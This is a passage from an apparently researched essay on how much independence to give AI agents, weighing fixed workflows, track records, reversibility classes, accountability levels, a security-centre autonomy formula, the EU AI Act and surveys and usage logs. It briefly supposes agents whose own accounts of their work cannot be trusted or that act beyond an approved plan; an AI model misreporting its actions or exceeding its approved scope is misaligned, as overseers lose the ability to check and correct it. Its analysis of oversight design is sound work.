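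Building a workflow also costs money. If it costs C to build, and each run costs a with the agent and r with the workflow, the workflow pays for itself after C/(a − r) runs. For the alarms this was $0.063/($0.001573 − $0.000034), or about 41 runs. For the other two tasks it was 31 and 50 runs. An agent is therefore cheaper for a request that comes up only a few times.

The workflow also saves only about $2.60 per thousand runs. Cheaper models would reduce that saving, but they would also make the workflow cheaper to build, so the break-even point would not move much. Cost is therefore a strong argument only when runs are expensive or volumes are very large. Trooskens and colleagues estimate that a million simple transactions a month would cost $555 with compiled code and $22,000 with a model call for each one.

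Trooskens and colleagues also tested different designs on 5,680 invoices, many of them poorly scanned. Text-matching rules alone correctly read only 20.3% of key fields, such as the invoice number and total. A fixed workflow that called a model for each reading step got 80.0%, the same as asking the model directly. AutoGen, a framework in which agents converse with each other, got 77.8% and took about five times the fixed workflow's median time. The test covered reading invoices, not deciding whether to pay them, so an agent had little to plan. The best designs still misread a fifth of the key fields, but later checks would catch many of these errors because a misread total will rarely match the order.

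Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues (2026) tested consistency more directly in *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance*. They used a script and a browsing agent to fetch breast-scan reports for 69 patients from a laboratory's website, then did the same a week later. The script found every report both times. The agent missed five in the first round and none in the second, although the patients and criteria were the same. The website's layout did not change, which favoured the script. The agent also ran on a small, older model, so a current agent might be more consistent.

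**Audit.** If an auditor asks why the company paid £50 more than the order, the reason is in the fixed workflow's code, which allows differences below 2%. One check of that rule covers every invoice. With the planning agent, the auditor has to read the record of each run and can't rely on the agent's own account of what it did. The auditor can also inspect a fixed workflow before it runs. As García-Carrasco and colleagues point out, this makes the steps reviewable but not necessarily correct. Similarly, automatic checks on the format of a model's answer will reject a total that isn't a number but accept a plausible but wrong number.

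**Unforeseen cases.** Suppose the chairs arrive in two deliveries and the warehouse records only the first. The fixed workflow sends the invoice to a clerk because the quantities don't match. The planning agent may find the second delivery note in an email and pay the invoice, which saves the clerk some work. But the agent may also accept a plausible but wrong explanation.

The fixed workflow refers a case to the clerk only if it detects something unusual. If a fraudster copies a real invoice and changes the bank account, the invoice will pass every check in the table, because nobody thought to add one that compares bank details. A planning agent might notice the new account, but the company can't count on that.

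In *Priced, not passed*, Theodoro and Theodoro (2026) found a milder example when they planted errors in the accounts of invented Brazilian companies. The fixed audit rules missed all 15 errors that involved delivery stamps in a date format they could not read, while an agent found all 15. But a new rule could catch those errors too, and the agent found only 20 of 45 errors in which the researchers had changed the wording more deeply. The agent also raised 47 false alarms, compared with 2 from the rules.

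In a separate comparison, Theodoro and Theodoro had a model transcribe each page and then applied fixed rules to the text. For 54 companies, this cost less than combining the rules with an agent, counting expected fines and the time wasted on false alarms. It did not cost more for any company. The results are exploratory because one of the study's validity checks failed, but they support using a model to read the pages and code to do the audit.

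### When fixed steps break or go out of date

The main objection to fixed steps is that developers can only write down the variations they know about. When García-Carrasco and colleagues built workflows from a single successful run, the alarm workflow solved 4 of 10 new cases and the song workflow solved 2. One example doesn't show which details will change. With three examples, both workflows solved all 10, but those cases used only wordings from the researchers' full set of examples. A real accounts team can't be sure that its examples cover what suppliers will send next year.

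Fixed steps can also become unnecessary when a newer model no longer has the weakness they were meant to correct. An engineer at Anthropic described building a system for long programming jobs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish early as it approached the limit on how much text it could handle at once, so the system regularly restarted it with a clean memory and a handover note. Claude Opus 4.5 largely stopped doing this, and the engineer removed the restarts. With Opus 4.6, the engineer also stopped dividing the job into short stages.

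Unnecessary structure can lower a model's performance. According to Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026), letting Opus 4.6 filter the output of its own tools raised its accuracy on a web-research test from 45.3% to 61.6%.

But developers fix steps for different reasons. Some steps make up for a model's weakness, and a better model may make them unnecessary. Others enforce an organisation's rules, such as requiring two people to approve a large payment. A company may want that rule however capable the model is, because it also protects against fraud by staff. The same article from Anthropic suggests asking for confirmation before actions that are hard to reverse, though it encourages developers to remove other structure. If developers recorded why they added each step, their successors would know which ones they can safely remove.

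An organisation can combine fixed steps and free choice to handle exceptions. *Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026) describes a system that Microsoft's cloud-networking group uses to deal with network faults. A new kind of fault goes to an agent, which can read data freely but needs approval to change anything. The system fixes the steps once there have been at least ten successful runs, at least 90% of runs follow the same sequence of actions, and the procedure passes its tests. It then uses a model only to interpret information. After at least 50 more successes, further tests and a human review, it can remove the model altogether.

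The system also reverses these changes when a procedure fails. When a firmware update changed the format of a command's output and broke a fixed procedure, the system brought back a model to read the new format. It restored the fixed version after a series of clean runs.

Over eight months, the share of runs that used no model rose from zero to about 45%. The agent's cost per incident fell by more than 70% while the number of incidents roughly doubled. Malik had no comparison group, so other changes may explain part of the saving. The thresholds are also fairly low. By the rule of three, 50 clean runs are still compatible with a failure rate as high as about 6%, so the system relies heavily on the tests and human review. It also can't reverse a change if nobody detects the failure.

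### How far the two views conflict

In Malik's system, as a procedure proves reliable, it needs less human approval and the agent has less choice in how to carry it out. At first the agent chooses what to do and a person approves each change. By the end, code follows fixed steps, and checks before the run replace approval during it.

The two views are therefore compatible for much of predictable work. The track-record argument is mostly about whether an agent needs approval to act, while the engineers are mostly concerned with how freely it can choose its method. The company with the chairs could follow both by fixing the steps of the invoice check and letting the agent pay matching invoices without a signature.

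Weiss (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, calls a similar arrangement the delegation pattern. Weiss classifies collaboration by autonomy (how independently the AI works on its task) and initiative (whether it waits for a person before starting). Delegation combines high autonomy within set boundaries with low initiative. It suits well-understood, self-contained tasks that an expert has already learned to specify by trying out instructions and correcting them. In Weiss's example, a researcher specifies a chain of tools and agents that extracts details from academic papers, and nobody intervenes while it runs.

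If the company's system had low initiative, it might pay every matching invoice a clerk submits, but it would not look for old bills to settle.

However, people who delegate a task tend to stop paying attention to its results. Weiss recommends checking a sample of the output and taking back control when it falls short. But if 5% of paid invoices were wrong, a random check of 20 would find at least one error only about 64% of the time. Weiss offers the pattern as design advice and has not tested it on working teams.

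Some disagreement remains even in predictable work, because if every step is fixed, there may be no agent left to trust. Hauptman would give an AI teammate a role made up of predefined actions, but an engineer might ask why that role needs more than a script. One answer is that a teammate can explain a refusal to a supplier or adapt to a colleague's absence, but nobody has predefined those parts of the role.

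*Agentic Business Process Management* (Calvanese, Casciani and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise called framed autonomy, in which an agent chooses its actions within the constraints and goals of a business process. For example, a purchasing agent could choose among suppliers' quotes but would have to follow the company's purchasing rules. The paper is a manifesto and doesn't show that agents will stay within those constraints.

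### The harder case of open-ended work

The two views are hardest to combine in open-ended work. Nobody can write the steps in advance, so the engineers want an agent that plans the steps itself. But past cases are a poor guide to the next one, so the agent has no relevant track record to justify letting it act without approval.

Suppose the chair supplier claims that a former buyer agreed to a price rise by telephone, and demands £30,000 in back payments. An agent could be very useful because it could search old emails, read the contract and work out who else was on the call, and no fixed workflow would cover all of that. But if it accepts a bad argument, the company could lose that money. It may also not know at the start who has the authority to settle the claim, since open-ended work can require an agent to find out what it is allowed to do.

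Engineers respond by limiting what the agent can damage. In 2024, Anthropic advised using agents in "trusted environments" and testing them extensively in sandboxes, isolated systems where mistakes do little harm. Its *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes separate permissions for each action, so a user can always let an agent read a calendar but require approval before it sends an invitation. The agent can then choose its own method while a person controls particular actions.

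Anthropic also lets users of its programming agent approve a whole plan at the start, because people may stop reading repeated requests for approval. Approving a plan in advance works less well as the task becomes more open. In one of Anthropic's examples, an agent is filing travel receipts when the expenses system rejects a hotel bill for exceeding a nightly limit. The agent had not planned for the limit because it did not know about it, so it asks whether to look up the company's policy.

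The supplier dispute would probably bring several such surprises. Stopping at each one would save the accounts team less time, but carrying on would take the agent beyond the approved plan. The company could let the agent read anything but forbid it to make payments or promises. Even then, a polite email asking the supplier for evidence might appear to concede part of the claim. Somebody has to decide whether the agent may send that email unsupervised, and knowing how predictable the work is doesn't help much with that decision.

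## The case for setting independence by consequences and responsibility

On a third view of autonomy, what an agent may do should be limited by the consequences of a mistake and by who would be responsible for it, and the structure of the work is at most a secondary guide. In deciding about the email, the accounts team could ask whether the company could take back a concession on a £30,000 claim if the agent got it wrong, and who would have to explain it to the finance director.

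Suppose an agent pays a company's regular suppliers every Friday. The amounts and rules hardly vary, and the agent has a long clean record. Then it sends £4,850 to the wrong account. The bank has to ask for the money back, and the recipient may already have spent it. The company also asks an agent for ideas for the summer party. Nobody can predict what it will suggest, but if half the ideas are bad, someone can delete them without any harm done.

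Predictability is not enough to justify independence. If it alone determined how much freedom an agent gets, the payment agent would get more than the party agent, which seems backwards. Predictability may still be relevant, because any company would prefer a payment agent that errs once in 10,000 payments to one that errs once in ten.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists eleven characteristics of a task that someone might hand to an agent, with separate entries for uncertainty, criticality (how bad a failure would be) and reversibility. The three Google DeepMind researchers want stricter limits on sending an email or making a trade than on drafting an email. They would give agents standing permission for routine tasks that are low in criticality and easy to reverse. Under their proposal, if a reversible task fails, another agent can automatically retry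 it, but a critical and irreversible one must stop or go to a person.

### What people can undo

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) ranks reversibility first among five properties that set the maximum level of automation for an action, because reversibility "converts an error into a cost". The other four are the severity of harm, the time available for review, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker can influence the action's inputs. Predictability is not one of the five, although attackers are one reason work is unpredictable. The time available for review matters because waiting can also do harm. If ransomware will spread before an analyst can read the request, the team must either let the agent act without individual approval or not automate the action.

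*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats reversibility as a property of the action, whoever authorises it, so asking for approval doesn't make an action reversible. Requiring a clerk's signature may stop a wrong payment from going out, but it doesn't make the money any easier to recover once it has been sent.

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) turn the idea into five classes and suggest a policy for each. The last column gives examples for the accounts team.

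| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy | In the accounts team |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing has changed | Act alone | Reading an invoice |
| R1, restorable | The agent can put back the exact earlier state | Act, then notify | Correcting a private spreadsheet after saving a copy |
| R2, compensable | A further action gives an acceptable result at a known cost | Ask, or use an agreed budget | Ordering a sample chair that the company can return for a fee |
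| R3, hard to recover | A person or outside process must help, or the effort has no clear limit | Ask every time | Paying the wrong account |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall or make up for the effect | Never act alone | Sending a supplier's confidential prices to a competitor |

An action counts as restorable only if someone has recorded the earlier state in full, the agent or its user already has the authority to restore it, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Because of the last condition, Waghmare and Sufi put any message intended for outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete it later. The agent in the supplier dispute therefore may not send its polite email unsupervised.

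The same rule would cover an email that says only "Thank you, we have received your invoice". That seems too strict, so a team also needs to consider severity, as Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an approval gate that sorts actions by both reversibility and potential damage. The gate blocks some actions outright, allows low-risk ones automatically, and sends the rest to a person.

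It can also be hard to tell whether an action is reversible. Waghmare and Sufi tested what happens when an agent edits a file, a colleague then edits another paragraph, and someone undoes the agent's change by restoring a saved copy. In all four test files, this erased the colleague's work. Merging the two versions instead kept the later edit, but left the conflict unresolved when both edits touched the same line. In another test, reopening a closed browser tab recovered an unsaved draft from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. None of the three recovered a draft from a rich-text editor. The researchers chose these cases to test particular claims, so the results don't measure how often undoing fails in ordinary work.

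People may also disagree about the classes. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools that agents can use. Sufi then reviewed a sample, mostly by approving AI-suggested ratings. Only 75 of the 148 ratings matched the draft, and most of the others were more cautious than the draft. Some of the disagreement came from different assumptions about who might see a change or who could reverse it. A team that finds it hard to judge how predictable its work is may therefore find the consequences no easier to judge.

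A policy based on reversibility can also require many approvals. Waghmare and Sufi applied theirs to recorded runs of an older agent, including 770 harmless runs in which it completed its task. Only 119 of those would have finished without a request for approval. The policy would have interrupted the rest however reliable the agent was at the task, and people who favor setting autonomy by track record want to prevent this kind of waste.

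### Who answers for the agent

When an organisation can't undo an error, someone has to be accountable for it. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) at ExxonMobil say that no agent should have more autonomy than its organisation is prepared to be accountable for. They call the permitted level the "allowed autonomy level" and rate agents' capability separately.

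| Level | The person's part | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| A1, "hands on" | Does the work, calling the agent as needed | Carry out one limited task when called |
| A2, "instructions on" | Gives instructions, decides and acts | Analyse and recommend |
| A3, "eyes on" | Supervises | Carry out a workflow of several steps, with safeguards on its actions |
| A4, "mind on" | Sets goals and limits | Plan and act without approval for each action, even if some actions are irreversible |
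| A5, "mind off" | Sets policies | Make and carry out decisions within those policies |

To choose an autonomy level, reviewers first rate the agent's capability from C1 to C5. The rating sets the highest autonomy level they can consider, so a C3 agent can have at most A3. They then ask whether the risk at that level is acceptable, considering the possible harm, reversibility, accountability and any safeguards. If it isn't, they consider a lower level. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, the organisation should redesign the application before using it.

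The important boundary is between A3 and A4. At A3, an action must meet at least one of three conditions: a person approves it, it is reversible, or there is some way to mitigate the harm. Approval makes an error less likely, while reversibility and mitigation make it less damaging. If a clerk approves a wrong payment, the payment satisfies the rule even if the money can't be recovered. The term "mitigation" is also vague and could cover measures as different as insurance and an apology.

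Zheng and colleagues give a coding agent that commits changes, or saves them to a shared history, as an example of reversible action, and contrast it with an agent that controls a chemical process. Waghmare and Sufi's tests suggest that the coding example needs qualifying. When a colleague had made a commit after the agent's, the usual undo command removed the colleague's commit from the current history and left the agent's in place. The colleague's file was still on the disk, so the damage could be repaired.

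ExxonMobil has used the levels on two systems. One finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. Zheng and colleagues rate its capability at C4 but allow it only A3, because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data that depends on it. The other helps engineers who must review about 20,000 reports from oil and gas fields each year. Its capability is C3 but its allowed level is A2, so it only gives advice. If an engineer chooses the wrong equipment, the mistake is hard to undo once the equipment is down a well, and it could endanger people.

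The advisory system follows a more fixed procedure than the data system. It sends each question to one specialist component, while the data system works out a sequence of steps from a broader goal. The advisory system has less autonomy because its errors could do more harm, whereas a decision based on formal structure might have given it more. The comparison is imperfect because engineers also need unwritten knowledge to interpret the reports, which makes the right answer harder to predict. Zheng and colleagues give no error rates for either system, so the two cases show how a company applied the levels but not whether it chose the right ones.

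People can also be accountable for an agent's actions without approving each one. A company is responsible for a wrong payment whether or not a clerk signed it off, and a manager can accept responsibility for an agent by setting its spending limit in advance. Someone still has to be responsible for deciding what the agent may do.

A more serious problem with using accountability as a ceiling is that it depends on how much responsibility an organisation is prepared to accept. A reckless organisation may accept a lot, especially when others would bear most of the harm. For example, a company that screens job applicants with an agent may never hear from the people it wrongly rejects. Its own sense of responsibility is then a poor limit on the agent's independence, which is one reason for the law to set another.

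### A formula that exchanges risk for simplicity

The five-level scheme for security operations centres from 2025 also takes risk into account, but combines it with other factors in a formula. In *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, an agent's autonomy A is

A = 1 − (λ1·C + λ2·R)(1 − T)

C is the complexity of the task, R is its risk and T is people's trust in the AI, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The weights λ1 and λ2 set how much complexity and risk count. Greater complexity or risk lowers autonomy (A), and greater trust raises it. The framework converts A into a level. At Level 3 (about 0.7 to 0.8), the AI acts alone and analysts step in only for exceptions. At Level 4 (about 0.9 to 1.0), it needs minimal oversight.

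The table shows what happens when both weights are 0.5. The values for each case are invented.

| Case | C | R | T | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutting down the payroll server: simple but dangerous | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Reconstructing an old attack from the logs: complex but harmless | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Paying a regular supplier, with a well-trusted agent | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
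| Any task, with complete trust | Any | Any | 1 | 1 |

In the first row, the weighted sum is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5. Multiplying by 1 − T, which is also 0.5, gives 0.25, so A is 0.75. Swapping the values of C and R doesn't change A, so the dangerous shutdown and the harmless investigation are both assigned Level 3. The supplier payment reaches Level 4 despite a risk of 0.9.

The first two cases would be treated differently if risk had a larger weight, but people could still offset risk with simplicity. If λ1 is 0.2 and λ2 is 0.8, reducing complexity by 0.4 would cancel out an increase of 0.1 in risk.

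The framework allows each weight to take any value from 0 to 1 and does not require the weights to sum to 1, so A can fall below its intended range of 0 to 1. For example, if both weights are 1, C and R are both 0.8 and T is 0.2, then A is 1 − 1.6 × 0.8 = −0.28. Requiring the weights to sum to 1 would fix this, but the weighted sum could then never exceed 1, so A could never be lower than T. An agent with a trust score of 0.9 would qualify for Level 4 on every task, including the most dangerous.

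The researchers could reply that complete trust never occurs. They calculate T from how well the AI explains itself, its past performance and its uncertainty:

T = α1·E + α2·P + α3·(1 − U)

The three weights must sum to 1. If all are positive, T reaches 1 only when the AI explains itself perfectly, has a perfect record and has no uncertainty. That resolves the problem at T = 1 but not at 0.9, which a good agent on routine work might reach. None of the three components measures how much harm an error would do. Predictable work is also likely to produce a good record and low uncertainty, so the formula lets predictability outweigh risk through T.

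A better reply is that the researchers don't rely on the formula alone. In their description of Level 2, the system waits for an analyst before it isolates a critical server or a privileged account. They also keep human oversight of decisions about taking down services and containing an attack across the whole organisation. The AI assistant in their simulated security centre needed approval for major actions. These rules are sensible, but they are fixed limits based on consequences, which the formula doesn't contain.

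To include such a limit, one could calculate A as before, calculate a separate ceiling from risk alone, and use whichever is lower. With a ceiling of 1 − R, A would fall from 0.75 to 0.2 for the payroll shutdown and stay at 0.75 for the investigation of the old attack. The exact ceiling is arbitrary, but high trust could no longer offset high risk. Zheng and colleagues' framework and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also set maximum levels, which makes them safer in this respect than a weighted sum.

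### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act also ties oversight to risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people must be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while they are in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Predictability isn't mentioned, although it could count as part of the context.

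Article 14 requires that overseers be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for unexpected behaviour and interpret its output. They must also be able to ignore, override or reverse that output, and to stop the system safely. They must be able to remain aware of automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The article doesn't generally require a person to approve every action. But for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, at least two competent people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

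These duties do not apply yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in regulated products covered by Annex I. Systems in use before the relevant date will generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

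The delay was partly due to late technical standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management. Companies therefore have little official detail on what effective oversight of an agent would involve.

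Article 14 also leaves out many of the agents in this debate. An agent that pays invoices for a furniture order would probably not count as high-risk, however much money it could lose. And the power to "reverse" an output is useful only while the output can still be reversed. A recruiter can reconsider a rejected applicant the same afternoon, but not after someone else has started the job.

### Why consequences may not be enough

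People who favour predictability can reply that nobody can weigh a consequence without knowing how likely it is. If p is the chance of an error and L is the loss it would cause, then

expected loss = p × L

For the wrong payment, L is up to £4,850. If the agent makes this mistake once in 1,000 payments, the expected loss is up to £4.85 per payment. If it makes the mistake once in ten, the expected loss is up to £485. A company might accept the first figure and would surely reject the second, but L is the same in both cases. To estimate p, the company needs a track record, which is good evidence only if the work is predictable. *Can You Undo It?* can show that a payment is hard to recover, but not whether this agent is likely to get it wrong.

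Under *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI, teams record how often the AI makes errors and how often reviewers wrongly accept its work, then use these rates to move tasks between levels of autonomy. Without the rates, a team could still rank tasks by how serious an error would be, but it couldn't compare the expected loss with the cost of checking.

This is a good reply, but it applies less at the extremes. If L is close to zero, as with the party ideas, the expected loss is small whatever p is. If L is very large, a team may never collect enough evidence to make the expected loss acceptable. For example, if an error would cost £1 million and the company will accept an expected loss of £10 per payment, the error rate can be at most 1 in 100,000. By the rule of three, the agent would need to make about 300,000 payments without an error to show this with 95% confidence. At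 200 payments a week, that would take nearly 29 years, and the supplier would have replaced the model many times before the test was finished.

Predictability therefore matters most between the extremes, where an error would do significant but tolerable harm. Much ordinary office work is probably in this range, including most payments to suppliers, so calling structure a secondary guide understates its importance there.

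A company can also limit L without knowing p. Tomašev and colleagues suggest capping the value of transactions for agents that have not yet earned trust. If the payment agent can send no more than £500 at a time and £2,000 a week, the company can directly lose at most £2,000 a week, even if the agent gets every payment wrong. The consequences view therefore has an advantage in new or unpredictable work, where p is unknown and a cap may be the only reliable protection.

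Caps work for money because money is easy to count, but the company can't limit how a supplier's lawyer will interpret an email. In the dispute over the £30,000, it doesn't know how likely the agent is to write a damaging sentence or how much that sentence would cost, and reading the email before it is sent takes a minute.

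## How much autonomy people and organisations actually grant

Even managers who haven't read these arguments have to decide how much autonomy to give an agent, such as whether it may email a supplier. Researchers have begun to study these decisions through surveys, usage logs and interviews with the engineers who build agents. If people follow the predictability view, they should give agents the most freedom in routine work and the least in work where every case is new.

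The evidence partly fits that pattern, but most of it comes from software development. The researchers recorded the type of task, its complexity or how people felt about it, but not its predictability, so the role of predictability has to be inferred.

### What developers at Microsoft would accept

In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked professional developers at Microsoft how far AI should go in their daily work. They emailed 8,000 people and received 1,193 responses. They dropped about a third of these because the written answers had no usable content, and others for reasons such as failed attention checks, which left 448 developers.

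Each developer chose two or three kinds of work and rated the tasks in them on how valuable they were, how much the developer identified with them, how accountable the developer felt for them, and how much mental effort they demanded. The developers then described where they wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years, and what they did not want it to handle. The researchers split these answers into 1,535 responses about particular tasks. Three AI models, by majority vote, placed each response on the five-level Endsley and Kiris scale at the highest level the developer would tolerate. Two researchers recoded a sample and agreed closely with the models.

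In 74% of responses, the developer went no further than the consensual level, where an agent's work takes effect only after a person signs off. In the rest, developers more often let the agent work with no real human involvement (16% of all responses) than let it go ahead unless they vetoed it (10%).

The amount of autonomy developers accepted varied greatly with the type of work. Choudhuri and colleagues report the differences as odds ratios, with development work as the baseline. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and a ratio above 1 means that developers tended to accept more autonomy than they did in development work. The last column of the table applies the ratios to a hypothetical developer who has a 30% chance of giving up the sign-off in development work.

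| Type of work | Examples | Odds ratio | Chance of giving up the sign-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality and risk | Testing, code review, security checks | 1.67 | 42% |
| Development | Coding, fixing bugs | 1 | 30% |
| Infrastructure and operations | Setting up and monitoring systems, customer support | 0.79 (not clearly different from 1) | 25% |
| Design and planning | System design, project management | 0.42 | 15% |
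| "Meta-work" | Mentoring, communication, learning, research, documentation | 0.33 | 12% |

In the raw data, developers gave up the sign-off in 26% of responses about quality and risk, the same share as across all the work. The ratio of 1.67 therefore probably depends partly on how the statistical model adjusts for who answered.

The table gives the predictability view some support, since generating tests and scanning for known security flaws are fairly routine, while no two system designs or mentoring conversations are alike. But Choudhuri and colleagues did not measure predictability, and their categories do not match it closely. They describe test generation, environment setup and documentation as well-scoped or rote tasks, but only test generation belongs to the category with the high ratio. Environment setup is part of infrastructure, and documentation is part of meta-work, which has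 the lowest ratio. Developers were fairly willing to let AI write documentation for their approval, so the ratio for mentoring alone may be even lower than 0.33.

The developers' reasons were also about things other than predictability. Some welcomed AI in testing because it was an extra safeguard against bugs, and because checking is already part of the job. One was worried about consequences and kept AI out of the lead in design because a mistake there "can derail entire projects". Another saw some work as a job for humans, writing that "mentoring and onboarding shouldn't be done by an AI". Yet onboarding is often quite predictable, since every new employee needs the same accounts and asks many of the same questions.

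### Letting an agent act and letting it decide

Choudhuri and colleagues examined two steps on the scale separately. At the action boundary, AI goes from making suggestions to producing work that the developer must still approve. At the decision-making boundary, that approval becomes optional.

Accountability most clearly affected whether developers let AI produce the work. When a developer's sense of accountability for a task was one standard deviation higher (roughly the gap between an average rating and a fairly high one), the odds of letting AI do so were 18% lower. One developer explained that approving a code review "puts my name on it".

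Identity and demand had their clearest effects on whether developers would let AI make the final decision. Each standard deviation increase in identity lowered the odds of giving up sign-off by 22%, while each standard deviation increase in demand raised them by 20%. Developers who loved a task might let AI draft it but wanted to keep the final judgement. Those whose work was exhausting were more willing to hand over that judgement, since reviewing an agent's work also takes effort.

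It seems odd that accountability matters while the developer still approves everything but stops mattering when approval becomes optional. One possible reason is that people who will have to answer for a piece of work want to have made it themselves, because reading someone else's code is a poor substitute for writing it. But accountability could also have the same effect at both boundaries. Its estimate at the decision-making boundary was 0.91, and the 95% confidence interval, from 0.76 to 1.09, includes the other boundary's estimate of 0.82.

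Developers were more willing to let AI decide in demanding tasks, which fits poorly with the predictability view because tasks that take a lot of thought are often less predictable. But a task can also be demanding because there is so much of it, and a single rating of demand can't separate this from hard thinking. One developer who wanted full automation complained of simply having too much to do.

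Developers with more experience of AI tools, and those more comfortable with risk, also accepted more autonomy. Years of experience building software made no clear difference.

Together, these factors explained only about 7% of the variation in the autonomy that developers accepted. The figure rose to 49% when Choudhuri and colleagues also accounted for each developer's general tendency to accept more or less autonomy. Much of the variation therefore seems to come from individual differences that the survey did not capture. The developers, all from one company that strongly encourages AI, were also describing what they want over the next few years, which may differ from what they allow their agents to do today.

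### What other people say they want

Predictability is also hard to isolate in surveys of wider groups. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks that people do on computers. The workers rated how much human collaboration each task would need, from 1 (the agent handles the task alone) to 5 (the agent can't function without continuous human involvement). The middle level, an equal partnership, was the most common answer in 47 of the 104 occupations. On nearly half of the tasks, workers chose more human involvement than AI experts thought necessary.

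When workers were at least moderately in favour of automating a task, Shao and colleagues asked why, and 46.6% of the answers included "repetitive or tedious" as a reason. People often mean this by predictable work, but the option combines two properties, so someone could choose it for a task that is dull but not predictable, such as chasing colleagues for late expense claims. Workers similarly gave a single rating for how far a task involved "dealing with uncertainty or making high-stake decisions". A high rating could reflect either, so the ratings don't distinguish between people keeping tasks for themselves because the work is unpredictable and doing so because mistakes would have serious consequences.

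Interpersonal communication most distinguished the tasks that workers placed at level 5. Microsoft's developers were similarly reluctant to hand over mentoring.

Workers also disagreed widely about how much they wanted the same task automated. After Shao and colleagues adjusted for workers' backgrounds and attitudes, differences between tasks explained only about 5% of the variation in these ratings. The share was about 40% in a subset of 238 tasks, but the researchers had selected those tasks partly because workers agreed about them. The survey ended in May 2025, when agents were much weaker than they are now.

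Microsoft has come closer to asking about predictability. For its 2026 Agent Confidence Index, it asked 300 technical experts how confident they were in agents on 101 tasks. The average score was 64 out of 100, and scores were highest for work that Microsoft describes as "both predictable and draining". Automated report generation scored highest, at 83.5. This fits the predictability view, but Microsoft's description again pairs predictability with drudgery. The index also measures confidence in agents rather than what people allow them to do, and Microsoft has a commercial interest in the results because it sells agents.

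In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 US adults with some experience of AI how much of a task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it. Between April and July 2026, each person rated nine everyday scenarios from a set of 45, on a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount). The average was highest for travel (2.40) and lowest for mental health and emotional support (1.51), with workplace tasks in between (1.96).

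People's written answers fit the predictability view fairly well. Of those who described how an AI should help with scheduling appointments, 76.8% asked it to carry out the task itself. For support with emotional distress, 91.9% asked for help or collaboration. But these tasks also differ in intimacy and in how much harm a mistake could do. Wheeler and colleagues chose the scenarios to cover common activities and did not systematically vary these properties.

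Trust in the agent was the best predictor of desired automation in the model. A one-point rise in trust went with a 0.47-point rise in desired automation, compared with 0.16 points for having already used AI for the task. But trusting an agent to do a task is already close to wanting it to do the task, so this result is less informative than it sounds. Controlling for trust may also hide part of the effect of predictability, if people trust agents more in predictable work.

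The results on identity seem to contradict those from Microsoft, but the two studies asked different questions. Wheeler and colleagues asked whether the results of a task affected a person's long-term well-being or identity, and found no clear effect. Choudhuri and colleagues asked how far people enjoyed a task and saw it as their own. A closer comparison is with people who feared that automation would make their lives less fulfilling, who did want less automation.

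### What people do with a real agent

Usage logs record what people do rather than what they say they would do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses use of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

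Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with around ten sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), while more experienced users did so in about 9%. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each action in advance and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this reading, people require fewer approvals as they learn but continue to pay attention.

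Experience may not be the only cause. At the time, the agent asked for approval of each action by default, and some beginners may not have changed that setting. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes replacing it with automated checks. The figures also cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published in February must have averaged about five a day. Light users therefore contribute only to the early part of the comparison, and the heavy users may have been more willing to approve everything from the start.

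Experienced users may also be able to predict what an agent will do with a familiar kind of request when newcomers can't. If so, people may grant autonomy when the agent becomes predictable to them, even though the work has not changed. The logs can't confirm this, because they record how many sessions a person has had, not how well they could predict what would happen next.

Greater capability does not fully explain the growth in autonomy. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns went from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth, without the jumps one would expect if each new model had caused it. Most turns remained short, with a median of about 45 seconds. Anthropic concludes that its models could handle more independence than people give them.

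### Complex work is not the same as unpredictable work

Anthropic also analysed about a million tool calls, or single uses of a tool, by agents that other companies had built on its models. A person was involved in some way in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% of calls on highly complex tasks, such as writing a compiler or finding unknown security flaws.

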